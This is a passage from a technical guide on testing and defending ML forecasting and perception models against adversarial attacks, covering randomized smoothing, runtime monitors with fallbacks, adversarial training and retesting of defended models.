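| ADAPT | None | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| ADAPT | Weak noise, after training | 0.49 | 0.54 |

For Trajectron++, the best version cut the attacked error by 90% but more than tripled the clean error, which gives a break-even share of 5.5%. Strong noise without retraining doubled the damage. ADAPT's clean and attacked errors both fell with weak noise and no retraining. Schumann and colleagues conclude that the best settings depend on the model, so the noise level needs its own sweep.

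Smoothing slows prediction, since 20 copies of the input need 20 predictions. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the time needed for prediction and certification the method's main weakness. The delay hardly matters for an hourly wind forecast, but it could rule out smoothing in an engine controller.

Smoothing can also provide guarantees, though these are better developed for classifiers. *Position* (2025) gives a formula in which the size of the perturbation a classifier can withstand grows with the noise level and with the gap between the two most likely classes. Regression has no classes, so it needs a different guarantee. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) describes this area as under-explored and derives a limit on how far the smoothed prediction can move. Using the model's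 gradients made the guarantee considerably tighter on a test task with rotated handwritten digits. Such a guarantee covers movement from the smoothed prediction, so a tester has to add the smoothed model's error on clean inputs before comparing the total with the acceptance limit.

### Runtime monitoring with a fallback

A monitor must detect dangerous predictions and respond to them. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, found that most research covers only detection. They stress that a monitor should be simple, because it must be more reliable than the model it monitors. For example, a monitor for a mobile robot can compare the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle detected by laser. For a wind forecast, the response might be to switch to a backup forecast or buy extra reserve power.

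Ferreira and colleagues also argue that a monitor should be judged by the share of harmful predictions it catches rather than by how well it spots unusual inputs, because some unusual inputs are harmless and the model can fail on ordinary ones. They warn that attacks are likely to fool general-purpose monitors, so a good result on faults does not carry over to attacks.

Lowering a detector's alarm threshold catches smaller attacks but causes more false alarms. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* measured false alarms and the forecast error under undetected attacks for two detectors on the electricity data. The attacker knew the detector and stayed just below its threshold. One detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs the input, and it raises an alarm if the reconstruction is poor. It gave four to five false alarms a month,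 and undetected attacks raised the forecast error to 225 kW. The other detector compares new readings with earlier forecasts of them. It gave two to three false alarms a year, and undetected attacks raised the error to 108 kW.

The paper nevertheless prefers the autoencoder because the attacker needed larger changes to cause each kilowatt of error. Total error matters more to an operator with an acceptance limit, and the simple detector did better on both total error and false alarms. The comparison used only 50 test points, and each detector protected a separately trained model, so it does not show which detector is better in general.

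### Driving models in 2020

In 2020, *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* compared four defences against five attacks on three networks that predict a steering angle from a camera image. The researchers scaled the angle to between −1 and 1 and counted an attack as successful if it moved the prediction by more than 0.3. Two attacks computed a new perturbation for each image, one with five gradient steps and one with a longer search. A third generated perturbations with a trained network. The other two each added a single "universal" pattern to every image.

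The defences worked as follows:

- Adversarial training added attacked images to the training data.
- Defensive distillation trained a second network partly to imitate the internal signals of the original, which smooths its gradients.
- Hardware monitoring looked for extra load on the car's graphics processor.
- Feature squeezing ran the model again on a blurred or coarser version of the image and raised an alarm if the two predictions differed too much.

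The table gives averages over the three networks. The adversarial training column shows success rates after training on the same kind of attack.

| Attack | Success without a defence | Success after adversarial training | Extra processor load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five gradient steps | 36% | 19% | 29 points |
| Longer search | 95% | 94% | 29 points |
| Generator | 99% | 100% | 1 point |
| Universal pattern | 100% | 100% | 1 point |
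| Universal pattern from a generator | 98% | 94% | 1 point |

Adversarial training helped only against the weakest attack, probably because the researchers added a fixed set of attacked images to the training data. Heinrich and colleagues instead recomputed the attacks as the network changed. Distillation helped against the two attacks that compute a perturbation for each image and did little against the others. Hardware monitoring detected the same two attacks, but only because the researchers assumed malware running on the car's own computer. It would miss tampering that occurs before the data reaches that computer.

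Feature squeezing was the only defence that worked to some extent against all five attacks. At the best threshold, it detected 78% of attacked images and raised a false alarm on 5% of ordinary ones. A lower threshold caught nearly all attacked images but raised a false alarm on 40% of ordinary ones. Even a 5% rate would mean one false alarm per second for a camera that takes 20 images a second. If one image in 1,000 were attacked, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be real.

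The 78% is also probably too optimistic, because the study left out a known attack tailored to feature squeezing. The researchers considered the attack unrealistic in a moving car because it took 20 to 30 seconds per example, even on small images of digits. But an attacker can compute a universal pattern in advance, as two of the study's own attacks did, and could try to make it evade squeezing too. The tailored attack comes from a 2017 paper by He, Wei and colleagues, subtitled "Ensembles of weak defenses are not strong", which also casts doubt on the study's recommendation to combine several defences. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how much a defence's success can depend on the attacks researchers choose.

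### A bilevel method for regression from 2025

Ordinary adversarial training assumes that an attacker wants the largest possible error. Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho (2025), in *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis*, model an attacker with a goal of their own, such as a homeowner who understates the distance to the station to get a higher valuation. Their method treats training as a game. The developer picks the model's weights w, and the attacker then alters some examples X to bring the predictions as close as possible to chosen targets. S(w) is the set of the attacker's best alterations. The developer solves

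minimise over w: max over X in S(w) of F(w, X)

F is the squared error on unaltered data plus the squared error on altered data, both measured from the true values. The problem is bilevel, meaning that one optimisation sits inside another. If several alterations serve the attacker equally well, the method assumes the attacker chooses the one that hurts the developer most.

Each altered example must stay similar to its original, so the attacker cannot, for example, claim that a distant house is next to the station. Benfield and colleagues tested linear models on wine quality and house price data, after altering a tenth of the test examples to push predictions up by two standard deviations. Their method had a lower error than ordinary linear regression and an earlier game-based method, but only with the right settings. It did best when the simulated attacker could alter only one or two training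 examples. With many more, the error rose to about the level of ordinary regression, because the model was trained against an unrealistically powerful attacker. They found the best settings by comparing errors on the test data, so the gain might well be smaller on new data.

The method would need changes before use on sensor data. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between the original and altered values. This ignores their size, so wind speeds of 4, 5 and 6 m/s count as identical to 8, 10 and 12 m/s. A limit for each input, as in the section on budgets, would be more suitable. The models are also linear, so the results may not hold for neural networks.

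Benfield and colleagues also use the attacker's solution to find vulnerable inputs. They treat an input that moved only a little, such as a wine's chloride content, as easy to exploit. But in a linear model, an attacker gains most by moving the inputs with the largest weights, so an input that hardly moved may have little influence on the output. A tester can check this by attacking one input at a time and measuring how far the output moves.

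### Retesting the defended model

The retest starts with adaptive attacks, which take the new defence into account. The table gives examples.

| Defence | Attack to run in the retest |
|---|---|
| Plausibility check or monitor | The largest error that raises no alarm, and harmless changes that raise false alarms |
| Independent sources | The same false values in every source that one attacker can reach |
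| Fewer or simpler inputs | Changes to the original data, before the software simplifies them |
| Adversarial training | Attacks that the training did not use, including a black-box attack |
| Smoothing | Gradients averaged over many noisy copies |
| Fallback | An attack on the inputs of the backup |

Tests should include false alarms because an attacker may want to trigger the fallback. If a wind farm's fallback is yesterday's forecast, someone who can set off the alarm just before a storm can make the farm use a bad forecast without causing an error in the model's own prediction.

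The tester then repeats the clean, noise and fault tests, since a defence can make these results worse. After retraining, the tester must also recalculate any proved bound, because the old one applies to the old weights. The model must still meet the original acceptance limit, however much the defence has reduced the error.

Each round of adjusting and retesting also fits the defence a little more closely to the test data. If the developer needs several rounds, the tester should keep one set of recorded data unused until the end. If the final version fails on that set, the remaining options are to restrict the model's use or not to deploy it.

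The plan already lists events that require a new test. Adding a defence or accepting a risk creates further conditions, and the decision needs another look when one of them changes:

- The second supplier starts to use the same source data as the first.
- Staff raise an alarm threshold because of too many false alarms.
- The operator retires the backup, or reduces the reserves that absorbed an error.
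- Someone attacks a similar plant, which makes a dismissed threat more plausible.
- The operator wants to use a restricted model in conditions that the restriction excluded.
- Researchers break the type of defence in use.

### Should an operator defend a model that passed?

Adding defences can be reasonable even when the test found no problem. Estimates of who might attack are uncertain, and a model may stay in service for years while attacks improve. Retraining and retesting after an attack could take months, during which the operator would have to keep using a vulnerable model or go without one. Some defences also have few drawbacks. Securing a feed does not make the forecast worse, and the extra training on attacked inputs made the electricity forecaster slightly more accurate.

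The case against adding defences comes mainly from robotics. *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021) found that robots with ordinarily trained models performed best in the real world, although attacks could make them crash. Training that provably ruled out such crashes significantly lowered everyday performance, and stricter requirements lowered it further.

Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, tested whether newer techniques had removed the tradeoff. They trained 456 models for three tasks. In one task, the models steered a simulated car by predicting the road's curvature from camera images, with 400 drives for each combination of model and training budget. Larger networks and vision transformers coped better with adversarial training, but at the larger budgets no model could drive safely.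 None of the adversarially trained models could handle autumn or night conditions, which were missing from the training data. Across all three tasks, the loss of accuracy outweighed the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude.

These results show that a defence can cause more accidents than it prevents, because a worse model does harm every day, even if no attack ever happens. They are several years old and concern models that read camera images, so they do not show that a forecasting model would be affected as much.

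For a model that passed with a good margin, the sensible default is to secure its inputs and leave the model unchanged. The wind farm model is an example, provided that it meets its acceptance limit, because adversarial training improved it so little. If the model passed narrowly, or a successful attack would be catastrophic, the operator can also train a defended version and run both through the same tests. This takes computing time and some of the tester's time, but it lets the operator decide from measurements of both versions rather than from a general argument about robustness and accuracy.
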